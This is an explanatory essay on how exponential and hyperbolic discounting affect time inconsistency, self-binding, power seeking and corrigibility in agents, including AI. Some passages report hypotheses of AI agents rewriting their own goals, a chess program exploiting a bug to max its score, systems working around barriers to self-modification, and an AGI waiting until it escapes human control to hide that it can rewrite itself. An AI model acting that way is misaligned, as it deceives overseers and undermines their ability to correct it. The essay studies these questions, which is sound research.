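# How the shape of time preference affects power seeking and self-binding in agents

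## Discounting, changes of plan and self-binding

Time preference is the way an agent weighs outcomes that arrive at different times. Most people would rather have 100 dollars today than 100 dollars in a year. Economists describe this preference by discounting. They multiply each future reward by a weight that depends on how far off it is, add up the results, and assume that the agent chooses the plan with the largest total. The agent's discount function determines the weights. An agent is anything that makes choices, including a person, a pigeon or a computer program. *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, a 2012 psychology paper on precommitment, uses the word in the same broad way.

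Economists usually use exponential discounting, in which each further period of delay cuts a reward's value by the same factor. An agent that discounts this way keeps to its plans. Under almost any other rule that weights rewards by their delay from the present, an agent will in some situations want to drop its own plan without having learned anything new. AI safety researchers have reason to ask how this difference affects agents' tendency to gain power over long horizons, rewrite their own goals, and accept correction or shutdown.

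It is not obvious whether hyperbolic discounting, the best-studied alternative to exponential discounting, makes an agent more or less suited to long schemes. Its curve drops steeply at short delays and then flattens out. The agent is therefore very reluctant to give anything up today, which seems to make it a poor candidate for such schemes, but it hardly minds waiting from year 50 to year 51. Laibson described the resulting conflict in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997). Seen from today, the discount rate between two far-off periods is low, but once the earlier period arrives, the rate between the same two periods is high. The agent thus makes patient plans and then acts impatiently, and if it notices the mismatch, it has a motive to restrict its own later choices.

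### Three discount functions

If a reward is delayed by t, an exponential agent gives it the weight δᵗ, where δ is between 0 and 1. A hyperbolic agent gives it 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means a steeper fall. A quasi-hyperbolic agent gives full weight to immediate rewards and βδᵗ to later ones, so the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. Laibson took this form from a 1968 model of altruism between generations and used it because it resembles the hyperbola but is almost as easy to work with as the exponential. Its extra impatience applies only between now and the first delayed step, and each step after that multiplies the weight by δ.

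| Discount function | Delay 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.97 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.737 | 0.048 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.001 | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.6, δ = 0.99 | 1 | 0.594 | 0.588 | 0.543 | 0.220 |

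The ratio of each weight to the one before it describes the shape of a discount curve. For an exponential agent this ratio is δ at every delay. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) shows that for the hyperbola with k = 1 it rises from 1/2 at delay 0 to 10/11 at delay 9. It keeps rising towards 1 and is about 0.98 by delay 50. The hyperbolic agent halves the value of anything it must wait one period for, but it is more patient than the exponential agent with δ = 0.97 when trading between delays 50 and 51.

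The shape of a discount curve is separate from the level of patience, which is how much weight the future gets overall and is set by δ or k. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, treat the hyperbolic parameter as a measure of far-sightedness, with smaller values for more far-sighted agents. Psychologists distinguish the steepness of a curve from its shape, as in *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*. The table includes patient and impatient agents of both shapes, so a hyperbolic agent may or may not care much about the distant future.

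It is hard to compare the two shapes at an equal level of discounting, because curves matched at one delay can differ widely at others. The exponential with δ = 0.5 and the hyperbola with k = 1 agree at a delay of one period, but at ten periods the hyperbola's weight is about 93 times as large. Moghimi and colleagues built a small example in which this matters. An agent on a grid commits to one of six prizes at different distances, some of them gambles, and discounts either exponentially with a factor of 0.8 or hyperbolically with k = 1. Under hyperbolic discounting, a risk-neutral agent chose a nearer prize than under exponential discounting, while risk-averse agents chose farther ones. The hyperbola's one-step factor starts below the exponential's and later rises above it, so the effect of changing the curve depends on which prizes are available.

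At long enough delays, hyperbolic discounting always gives rewards more weight than exponential discounting does. Even the exponential agent with δ = 0.97 gives less weight than the k = 1 hyperbolic agent to anything 169 or more periods away. The exponential weights add up to 1/(1−δ), which is about 33 for δ = 0.97. This total serves as a rough effective horizon, or how far away rewards can be and still carry appreciable weight in the agent's choices. Hyperbolic weights have no finite total, as Lattimore and Hutter note, so a hyperbolic agent's horizon depends on where one decides to call a weight negligible.

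### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a simple example of a change of plan. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with broad competence at roughly human level or above.) An agent multiplies the value of money t days away by 1/(1+t). On Monday, it knows that on Tuesday it will have to choose between receiving 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday.

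On Monday the 16 is one day off and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days off and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent wants its later self to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is immediate and worth 16, while the 30 is one day off and worth 15, so the agent takes the 16. Its preference changes only because both prizes are a day closer; the prizes, the agent's information and its discount function are the same on both days.

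An exponential agent never reverses its preference in this way. On Monday it compares 16δ with 30δ², and on Tuesday it compares 16 with 30δ, which is the same comparison divided by δ. It prefers the 30 on both days if δ is above 16/30, or about 0.53, and the 16 on both days if δ is below that. Even the extremely impatient agent in the table, with δ = 0.5, prefers the 16 on both days. The same consistency holds for any pair of rewards and any amount of advance notice, because s extra periods multiply both sides by δˢ and leave their order unchanged.

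Not every hyperbolic agent reverses on every choice. Miller and Yampolskiy work through only the case k = 1, but the same algebra shows that a hyperbolic agent switches on this pair of prizes when k lies between 0.875 and 7. A more patient agent prefers the 30 on both days, and a less patient one prefers the 16 from the start. The quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 also prefers the 30 on both days, because on Tuesday it still values the 30 at 17.8. If the smaller prize were 20, this agent would reverse too. The two families differ on which prizes produce a switch, but both predict one for suitable prizes. *It will be worth it, in the end*, a 2026 article on everyday choices over time, shows this similarity by moving a pair of rewards equally far into the future.

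Such an agent can still be rational in the economist's sense, because at each moment it has complete and transitive preferences and takes the option it ranks highest. Miller and Yampolskiy liken the Monday agent and the Tuesday agent to two people who want different things, neither of whom is making a mistake.

### Sliding and anchored weights

The reversal also depends on the assumption that the agent counts delay from the present. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the paper that founded the subject, illustrates this with a person who gives a certain weight to drinking champagne next September 26. The weight changes as the day approaches if he chose it because the day is many months away, but stays the same if he chose it because the day is his birthday. Weights that depend on the delay from now are sliding weights, while those that depend on the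 date, counted from a fixed start, are anchored.

Suppose the agent in the example fixes its weights on Monday at 1 for Monday, 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, and keeps them. On Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits as planned, even though its discount curve is hyperbolic. The choice of anchor matters, because the agent would have taken the 16 if it had fixed its weights on Tuesday. Moghimi and colleagues give an artificial agent anchored weights like these, counted from the start of its task.

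Ko and Huh (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Recursion*, distinguish these cases by two properties. Let D(s,t) be the weight that an agent applies at time s to a reward at time t. Discounting is multiplicative if D(s,t) = D(s,u) × D(u,t) for any moment u in between, so that discounting in two stages gives the same weight as discounting in one. It is time-homogeneous if D depends only on the delay t − s, meaning that the weights slide. The sliding hyperbola is not multiplicative. Its weight from Monday to Wednesday is 1/3, but the two one-day steps, each taken from its own starting day, give 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and this mismatch produces the reversal. The anchored hyperbola is multiplicative, since its second step is 2/3 and 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, but it is not time-homogeneous. Only exponential discounting has both properties, a result that goes back to Strotz and that Lattimore and Hutter extended to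 weights that change with the agent's age.

Multiplicative discount weights make an agent time-consistent, meaning that the plan it prefers now for a later moment is the one it will still prefer when that moment arrives.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees that its preferences will change. Economists distinguish two extreme cases, which O'Donoghue and Rabin define in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). A naive agent believes that its future preferences will match its present ones, while a sophisticated agent knows exactly how they will differ. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that real people are somewhere in between.

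On Monday both kinds of agent prefer the 30. The naive agent expects to wait, so it does nothing, and on Tuesday it takes the 16. The sophisticated agent foresees that without some intervention it would do the same, and so end up with something worth 8 on Monday instead of 10. It would therefore give up as much as 2 on Monday for a device that made Tuesday's choice in advance. Equivalently, it would give up as much as 6 of the 30, since a guaranteed 24 on Wednesday is worth exactly 8 on Monday.

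Foresight changes behaviour even when no commitment device is available. If someone offers the agent 9 on Monday to withdraw entirely, the naive agent refuses because it expects to end up with 10. The sophisticated agent accepts because it foresees that it would end up with only 8. An agent with foresight can respond in two ways, which Strotz called precommitment and consistent planning. Precommitment removes or penalises the later option, while consistent planning means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually carry out.

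### Power, self-binding and corrigibility

In the AI safety literature, power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The definition comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). The paper's examples are money, which helps with most things a person might want, and physical restraint, which hinders most of them. Someone with a year's savings can retrain, move to another city or sit out a bad job market, even if she doesn't know yet which she will want. The paper also defines a formal measure called POWER, which is roughly how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over many possible goals. The measure includes a discount rate, but it only covers exponential discounting.

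Self-binding is acting now to restrict or change what one's later self will choose. Angeletos and colleagues (2001) give the example of a person who puts the alarm clock on the other side of the room. Strotz had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, at the cost of some interest. Laibson's version is an asset, such as a pension fund, that its owner cannot turn into cash at once. An agent that can edit itself can also bind itself by rewriting its own goals or decision procedure, which is called self-modification. In Miller and Yampolskiy's version, the agent replaces the weight 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since the change. The new weight is the anchored hyperbola. All these acts close off options, whereas power consists largely in having them. Strotz thought people bind themselves less often than one might expect because they are unsure of their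 future tastes and opportunities and will accept a loss to keep choices open.

Corrigibility means that an agent does not resist correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, introduced the idea. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2014) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems* is stricter and requires that the agent have no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators. A learner driver meets the looser standard if she lifts her foot off the accelerator when the instructor tells her to, even though she is sure she had room. She would fail both standards if she had disconnected the instructor's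 brake before setting out.

### Four views

Views differ on how the shape of an agent's time preference affects its behavior. One view is that the shape has little lasting effect, because a capable agent will notice any inconsistency in its preferences over time and remove it. Another is that an inconsistent agent keeps putting off gaining power, since doing so usually requires a sacrifice now and brings benefits later. A third, opposing view is that an agent can revise its plans every period and still add to its resources every period, without limit. A fourth is that the shape is mostly a detail, because how much power an agent seeks depends on how patient it is.

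Most of the relevant results come from research that was not about AI. Strotz wrote about thrift and spendthrifts, and Laibson about falling American savings rates. Psychologists' experiments on animals such as pigeons suggest roughly hyperbolic discounting, and biologists study such choices to explain how animals forage. Applying these findings to artificial agents is an inference, and it is weakest where those agents differ most from people and animals. A consumer can lock money away but can hardly rewrite her own discount function, as an artificial agent might. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier work that modelled an agent able to make its preferences consistent by changing them.

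## The view that capable agents will make themselves consistent

An agent with sliding hyperbolic weights makes plans and later drops them, which is a loss by the standards it held when it planned. The argument is that a sufficiently capable agent will notice this loss, trace it to its own discounting and change how it discounts. It would then keep to its plans as reliably as an exponential agent does, so the shape of its original curve would matter only until it made the change.

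Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to discount exponentially instead, which makes their plans consistent over time. In some people this training permanently changes their tastes, while in others the original discount function persists and occasionally leads to splurges and binges. A machine that can edit its own code might make the change faster and more completely.

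### What inconsistency costs

The standard argument that inconsistency is a defect is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that together leave it poorer. *Against Discount Rates* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies this argument to discounting. An agent whose discount curve is not exponential may pay a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 instead of option B in 2010, and then pay another dollar in 2009 to switch back to B.

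The agent that weights money t days away by 1/(1+t) can lose money this way. Suppose that on Monday it holds a claim to 16 on Tuesday, and a trader offers to swap this for a claim to 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1. The agent values the two claims at 8 and 10, so it pays. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the swap for a fee of 0.50. The agent now values the 30 at 15 and the 16 at 16, so it pays again. It ends up with its original 16, less 1.50 in fees. On both days, the agent would have preferred making no trades to making both.

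The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used arguments of this kind to make a general prediction. *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that self-improving systems will try to approximate rational economic behavior, and that almost all of them will protect their utility functions, the scores by which they rank outcomes, from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, explains why machines should come closer to rational behavior than people or animals do. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem push an agent to lose only the irrationalities that somebody is currently exploiting. A system that can inspect its own structure will consider every possible weakness and has an incentive to remove them all, as long as this does not take too many resources.

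Omohundro did not mention discounting in the talk. His example of an exploitable agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles. Those preferences conflict at a single moment, whereas a hyperbolic agent's preferences are consistent on any one day and conflict only across time. Extending Omohundro's prediction to time preference requires a further assumption, that an agent should count it as its own loss when its later self undoes its plans.

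Miller and Yampolskiy think that capable agents will make themselves consistent because of what a utility function is. If Monday's agent were content for Tuesday's agent to weigh the two days differently, then the weights it used on Monday would not really be its weights. Their argument also eases an apparent conflict in Omohundro's work. He predicts that agents will make themselves consistent and that they will protect their utility functions, but an agent with a sliding function can become consistent only by editing that function. If it leaves the function alone, it will trade off the same two dates differently from one day to the next, so it has to change the function to keep its present trade-offs.

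Omohundro allowed some exceptions to goal protection. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent makes itself value retaliation, even when retaliating harms its other interests, so that others will believe its threats. Miller and Yampolskiy generalize this to any change that improves how other agents behave, and they count an inconsistent agent's future selves among those other agents.

The money pump is a fairly mild threat. The trader needs a new pair of prizes for every round and an agent that does not foresee the second trade. A sophisticated agent will not pay on Monday for a swap that it expects to reverse on Tuesday. Credit also offers some protection. Miller and Yampolskiy show that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially at that rate. At 1% a day, a claim to 30 on Wednesday lets the agent borrow 29.70 on Tuesday, so it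 has no reason to take the 16 instead. It may still spend the loan sooner than it had intended on Monday.

Foresight does not remove the whole loss, however. Lattimore and Hutter model an agent that knows its weights will change as a series of players, one for each time step, each choosing one action by its own weights. In their example, the first player can take something it values at 8 or leave the choice to the second player. The second player could bring about an outcome the first values at 9, but it prefers one the first values at 5. The first player therefore takes the 8, when it could have had the 9 if the second player had shared its weights.

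Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a series of players has at least one plan from which no single player wants to depart. There may be several such plans with different rewards, and the theory does not determine which one the players will follow. Lattimore and Hutter saw this as a further reason to use consistent weights from the start.

### Which weights are consistent

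An agent that wants to make its preferences consistent over time has to know which discount weights would do that. Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far in the future the reward is, only exponential weights are consistent.

Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general theorem for agents whose discount functions may change with age in any way. As before, D(k,t) is the weight that the agent uses at time k for a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

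D(k,t) = αₖ × D(1,t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, the weights the agent uses at any later time must be its original weights multiplied by a single number.

This condition is sufficient. If an agent multiplies all its weights by the same positive number, it multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the same.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose the agent at time 1 is indifferent between two rewards at different future dates, but the agent at time k weights those dates in a different proportion. The agent at time k will then strictly prefer one of the rewards. If we increase the other reward by a small enough amount, the agent at time 1 will prefer that one while the agent at time k still prefers the first, so the agent will change its plan. A consistent agent must therefore keep the proportion between the weights of any two dates fixed,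 which means that its weights at time k are its weights at time 1 multiplied by a single constant.

The agent in the money pump fails this test. On Monday it gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3. On Tuesday those weights are 1 and 1/2, so Tuesday's has doubled while Wednesday's has been multiplied by only 1.5.

Strotz's result follows from two equations. If the weights slide, then D(2,t+1) = D(1,t), because both rewards are equally far from the moment of choice. If the agent is also consistent, then D(2,t+1) = α₂ × D(1,t+1). Together these give D(1,t+1) = D(1,t)/α₂, so each weight is the same fraction of the one before it, which is exponential discounting with δ = 1/α₂.

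An agent whose weights do not slide can start with any weights and still pass the test, as long as it keeps them. A comment on the forum post *What information can be derived about utility functions from behavior?* applies this to self-modification. The proof that non-exponential discounting is inconsistent covers only agents built to keep measuring delay from the present, so the proof might not apply to an agent that could change this part of its design.

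An agent does not have to be perfectly consistent to avoid most of the loss. Lattimore and Hutter measure the distance between the weights used at two times by adding up the absolute differences over all the dates still to come. Call this distance Δ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's loss from its later changes of plan, valued by its original weights, is at most

ε + Δ(1,t) + Δ(1,2) + Δ(2,3) + … + Δ(t−1,t),

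where t is the time by which the original plan has at most ε of its value left to deliver. Rounding errors in an exponential function therefore do little harm, and the same goes for ignoring everything beyond a sufficiently distant cutoff. But the bound grows with the number of steps, and Lattimore and Hutter constructed a case in which the loss comes close to it. A small mismatch can become expensive if the agent repeats it for long enough.

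By this standard, a patient hyperbolic agent is already nearly consistent over short periods. With k = 0.01, it gives Wednesday 0.9902 of Tuesday's weight on Monday and 0.9901 when Tuesday arrives. With k = 1, the two figures are 0.67 and 0.50. Even the patient agent is less consistent about plans it makes well in advance. From 100 days away, it gives the later of two neighboring days 0.995 of the earlier day's weight, but this falls to 0.990 when the earlier day arrives.

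### Freezing the weights

In Miller and Yampolskiy's repair, the agent stops counting delay from the present and counts it from the day of the repair, so its weights no longer slide as time passes. An early comment under *Against Discount Rates* contains the same idea, that an agent able to modify itself will want to replace the moving present in its discount function with the fixed time of the modification.

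Suppose the agent makes the change on Monday. After m days, a reward that is t days away will arrive t+m days after that Monday. On Monday the agent gave that date a weight of 1/(1+t+m), and it keeps using that weight after the change.

The repaired agent is consistent, but it is not exponential. One can see how patient it is at a given age by dividing all its weights by 1/(1+m), the weight it gives to the present. A reward t days away then has a relative weight of

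(1+m)/(1+m+t) = 1/(1 + t/(1+m)).

The agent's relative weights m days after the repair follow another hyperbola, with k equal to 1/(1+m). On the day of the repair k is 1, after nine days it is 0.1, and after 99 days it is 0.01. An exponential agent's relative weights would stay the same however many days had passed.

| Days since repair (m) | Weight of tomorrow relative to today | Weight of a day 10 days ahead relative to today | Reward tomorrow that is worth 16 today |
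|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 32.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 24.00 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 17.60 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 16.16 |

Without the repair, the agent would stay in the top row forever. Miller and Yampolskiy do not discuss this rise in patience, but it follows from their formula. It is also what the agent wanted on Monday, since it already regarded days 99 and 100 as almost equally important. Only the repaired agent acts on that judgment.

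The shape of the original curve therefore still matters after the repair. The agent no longer changes its plans, but its willingness to wait one more day eventually exceeds that of any exponential agent with δ below 1. It passes the agent with δ = 0.97 after 32 days. The date of the repair also matters. An agent that waits until day 99 to freeze its weights will freeze the steep curve it has that day, and only then will its patience start to rise from 0.50.

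Consistent planning, Strotz's alternative to precommitment, has nearly the opposite effect on patience. In his continuous-time model, a person who plans consistently acts like an exponential discounter whose rate matches the slope of the person's true discount curve at delay zero, where a hyperbola is steepest. With k = 1, the planner would multiply value by about 0.37 for each period of delay, at every age. Strotz warned that the problem becomes more complex if a person makes one separate choice per period, so this figure may not apply to an agent that acts in steps.

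An agent that can rewrite its weights has little reason to settle for consistent planning, because it can freeze its current way of trading off dates and get the plan it ranks highest. Strotz held that a person would always choose precommitment over consistent planning if the future were certain, and that uncertainty makes people reluctant to bind themselves. Uncertainty is a weaker objection to freezing than to a locked savings account, because an agent that has fixed only how it trades off dates can still respond to news, while a saver is committed to a particular action that may turn out to be a mistake.

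### A horizon that grows with age

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, had already studied agents with anchored weights. He defined the effective horizon as the number of steps ahead that contain half of the agent's remaining discount weight. For an exponential agent with a factor of 0.95, this is about 13.5 steps at any age. If the weight on step k is instead 1/(k(k+1)), or roughly 1/k², the effective horizon at step k is exactly k steps. The horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age whenever the weights fall as a power of k steeper than 1/k.

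Hutter saw this as an advantage. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. With a growing horizon, the designer does not have to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter added that people aged k years seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

His definition needs discount weights with a finite sum, but the weights of the plain hyperbola, 1/(1+t), have an infinite sum. Raising 1/(1+t) to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite. An agent that keeps the resulting curve tied to a fixed starting date, rather than restarting it at each moment, has Hutter's power discounting.

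In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) ran an agent of this kind in a simple simulated environment. At each step the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a course that paid 1,000 on every sixth step and nothing in between. Taking the small reward restarted the course. The agent knew exactly how the environment worked, so only its discounting or planning method could cause differences in behavior. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792, and one that always held out for the large reward earned 33,000.

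The weights in the power-discounting run were the date raised to the power −1.01, which makes them almost identical to a frozen hyperbola with k = 1. For about 100 steps the agent took only small rewards. It then began to collect the large one, returning to the small rewards for shorter and shorter stretches in between, and by the end it pursued only the large reward. It earned 15,412 in total. The researchers compared each action with the plan that the agent had held one step earlier and found no inconsistencies. (A sliding hyperbolic agent in the same environment, at one setting, kept planning to go for the large reward and never went.)

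Lamont and colleagues attribute the change to the agent's growing horizon. A longer horizon would push the agent in that direction, but the weights alone do not explain why the change took so long. At the first step, a reward six steps away has about a seventh of the weight of an immediate one, so the 1,000 is worth about 140, while a small reward at every step until then is worth about 10 in all. A perfect planner with these weights would have waited for the large reward from the beginning.

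The agent planned imperfectly because it used an approximate search that samples possible futures. For this run, the researchers set the search to try unpromising actions less often, since a higher setting produced erratic behavior as the weights shrank. The long short-sighted phase may therefore be largely a product of the search. The case for rising patience rests on the algebra and Hutter's results, and the run adds little to it.

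### Keeping the goal after a self-modification

The repair would be of little use if the agent might later rewrite itself for the worse. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this is a danger. In its models, each of an agent's actions can also select the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation the highest possible score.

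Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. If it scores future situations by whatever utility function it will have at the time, it will make the replacement and stop caring about chess. Everitt and colleagues call such agents "hedonistic". An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current utility function and predicts how the modified version of itself would act. It leaves the bug alone because its successor would play worse chess.

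Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. By harmless they mean that the agent continues to act well by its original utility function, which may not be what its designers want.

The models used by Everitt and colleagues have an exponential discount factor, so the agent and its later selves agree on how to trade off dates unless it modifies itself. An agent with sliding hyperbolic weights should modify itself once if it meets the same two conditions, predicting what its later selves will do and judging the result by its present weights. It would prefer to freeze those weights. Its successors would then rank plans as it does, so it would have no reason to change its discounting again. Everitt and colleagues did not prove this extension of their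 argument.

The argument does not apply to naive agents. A naive agent resembles the ignorant agent in these models, because it predicts its later choices from its present preferences. It expects to carry out its plans, so it sees no inconsistency to repair. An agent could be very good at chess or engineering and still be naive. To make itself consistent, it needs an accurate model of its own future choices as well as general ability.

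### Reasons the repair might not happen

Miller and Yampolskiy do not predict that every such agent will repair itself. They give six reasons why one might not, at least at first:

- Its creators may have restricted its access to its own utility function.
- It may dislike changing the function, or the change may interfere with its other goals.
- It may be able to control its later self by other means, for example by leaving it with less intelligence, information or resources.
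- It may prefer to wait until it is no longer under human control, so as not to reveal that it can rewrite itself.
- It may have something more urgent to do.
- It may have no single measure of elapsed time to use for m. Clocks run at different rates depending on speed and gravity, which would matter to an agent that expected to travel close to the speed of light.

Omohundro's talk addresses the point about restricted access. He expects an intelligent system that would benefit from modifying itself to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. It might build another agent to do the computations it cannot do itself, or add a layer of software it can edit. He thinks a built-in revulsion against self-modification would fail for the same reason. But he also assumes that a system removes its irrationalities only if doing so does not take too many resources. An agent that rarely faces a preference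 reversal may therefore gain too little from the repair to justify working around a barrier.

To illustrate the conflict with other goals, Miller and Yampolskiy describe a person who is attracted to very charitable people but dislikes how often they put strangers ahead of their families. That person might not want to edit out the dislike, because they would then no longer mind being neglected by a spouse. Freezing a discount function seems to sacrifice less, because the agent keeps all its current goals and trade-offs and gives up only a change in them that it does not want.

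An agent that controls its later self by other means has also dealt with its inconsistency, so this possibility barely weakens the view that capable agents will end up keeping to their plans. Miller and Yampolskiy point out, however, that the agent has to specify in advance what its later self should do in each likely situation, and that a less intelligent later self may make bad decisions. Freezing the weights avoids both problems, so an agent that could do either would usually have reason to freeze them. Relativity hardly matters to an agent that stays on Earth.

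An agent that waits for a better moment to repair its inconsistent time preferences, or attends to something more urgent first, only delays the repair. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an agent racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where spending a few nanoseconds on the repair would put some of those resources permanently out of reach. That agent has a reason to postpone the repair, but it could still make it later.

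For a hyperbolic agent, though, a delay can become permanent without such an emergency, because the repair has an immediate downside and a later benefit. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of value on the day of the repair and gains 5 two days later. With k = 1, repairing today is worth −1 + 5/3, or about 0.67. Repairing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/4, or 0.75, and repairing the day after is worth 0.67 again. The agent therefore decides to wait until tomorrow, when it faces the same values and decides to wait again. An agent that knows its preferences will shift, but trusts itself to fix them tomorrow, may never do so. If it foresaw the repeated delay, it would repair itself today, since 0.67 is better than the 0 it would get from never doing the repair.

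## The view that inconsistent agents put off gaining power

Gaining power, like repairing a discount function, usually requires a sacrifice now for a benefit later. A person who wants more money or influence first has to save, study or do favors, and an artificial agent that spends time acquiring computing capacity gets less of its assigned work done. Agents with present-biased preferences, which give extra weight to immediate outcomes, tend to postpone such tasks. On this view, an inconsistent agent may keep planning to gain power without ever starting.

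The economic theory behind this argument is well developed, but applying it to AI is an inference. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who supplied much of the theory, wrote about tax returns, diets and retirement savings. Miller and Yampolskiy come closest to making the inference. They describe a person who plays video games today, intends to clean his room tomorrow, and makes the same choice again the next day, but they do not argue that an AGI would put off gaining power. In their example of a race for resources, the AGI postpones only the repair of its preferences.

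### A six-step project

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 4 at every step. It can also, only once, spend six steps on a project that yields nothing until the sixth step, when it yields 100. The agent can't stop the project once it has started, and afterwards it goes back to collecting 4 per step. Without discounting, the agent gives up a total reward of 24 during the project and gains 100.

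The agent gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+t). Over steps 0 to 6, its main options have these values:

- Starting now brings 100 at step 5 and 4 at step 6, worth 100/6 + 4/7, or 17.2.
- Starting tomorrow (at the next step) brings 4 now and 100 at step 6, worth 4 + 100/7, or 18.3.
- Never starting brings 4 at all seven steps, worth 10.4.

Waiting one step delays the prize, which is a loss of 2.4 for the agent. But it also lets the agent take 4 now and give up 4 at step 6 instead, a gain of 3.4. A naive agent therefore takes the 4 and plans to start at the next step. It then faces the same three numbers and makes the same plan again. It collects 4 per step forever, even though at every step it would rather start at once than never start.

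For this discount function, the same algebra gives a general rule. If the project takes n steps and yields R at the last one, and the agent otherwise receives r per step, waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the prize by R/(n(n+1)) and adds rn/(n+1) in other rewards. The agent therefore waits if n² is greater than R/r. Here R/r is 25, so the agent puts off a six-step project but would start a four-step one immediately. If the prize were 10,000, the agent would still put off any project longer than 50 steps. The prize needed to get a naive agent started grows with the square of the project's length, so the delay mainly affects long projects. A more patient hyperbolic agent, with k = 0.5, would start the six-step project immediately.

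### Why an exponential agent starts at once or never

An exponential agent never behaves this way. Let G be what it gains by starting now compared with never starting:

G = 100δ⁵ − 4(1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴ + δ⁵).

If the agent starts d steps later, every reward it gains or gives up is d steps further away, so a gain of G from starting now becomes δᵈG. Since δ is below 1, a positive gain is largest when d is 0, and the agent starts at once. If G is negative, δᵈG is negative for every d, and the agent never starts. If G is zero, the agent is indifferent. In this example, G is positive when δ is above about 0.63. The proof does not depend on the example's numbers, so it covers any project that stays available on the same terms.

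When a hyperbolic agent waits, the weight it gives the nearest costs falls by a larger factor than the weight it gives the distant prize. The gain therefore rises at first and then falls as the wait gets longer.

| Steps before starting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over never starting, hyperbolic, k = 1 | 6.87 | 7.91 | 7.63 | 7.13 | 6.62 | 6.14 |
| Gain over never starting, exponential, δ = 0.7 | 5.04 | 3.53 | 2.47 | 1.73 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

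The exponential agent in the table is impatient and at first gains less from the project than the hyperbolic agent does, but it still starts the project immediately.

### How foresight limits the delay

A sophisticated agent knows what it will do if it waits. The table shows that the agent would rather start in one, two or three steps than start now, but would rather start now than in four. It therefore tolerates a wait of at most three steps.

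Suppose the agent expects to start at step 3, or failing that at step 7, step 11 and so on. At steps 0, 1 and 2, it expects to start within three steps, so it waits. At step 3, waiting would mean a delay of four steps, so it starts, as it expected to.

Game theorists call such a plan a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It specifies an action for every situation that could arise, and none of the agent's selves at different steps would want to depart from it. Even the parts of the plan that the agent never carries out affect what it does. The agent starts at step 3 only because it would otherwise wait until step 7.

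The six-step project has four equilibria of this kind. In one, the agent would start at step 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the others shift this sequence by one, two or three steps. The working paper *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) showed that this pattern is general. If a sophisticated agent tolerates a wait of at most d periods, its plan must have it ready to act every d+1 periods, so it may delay a little but not forever.

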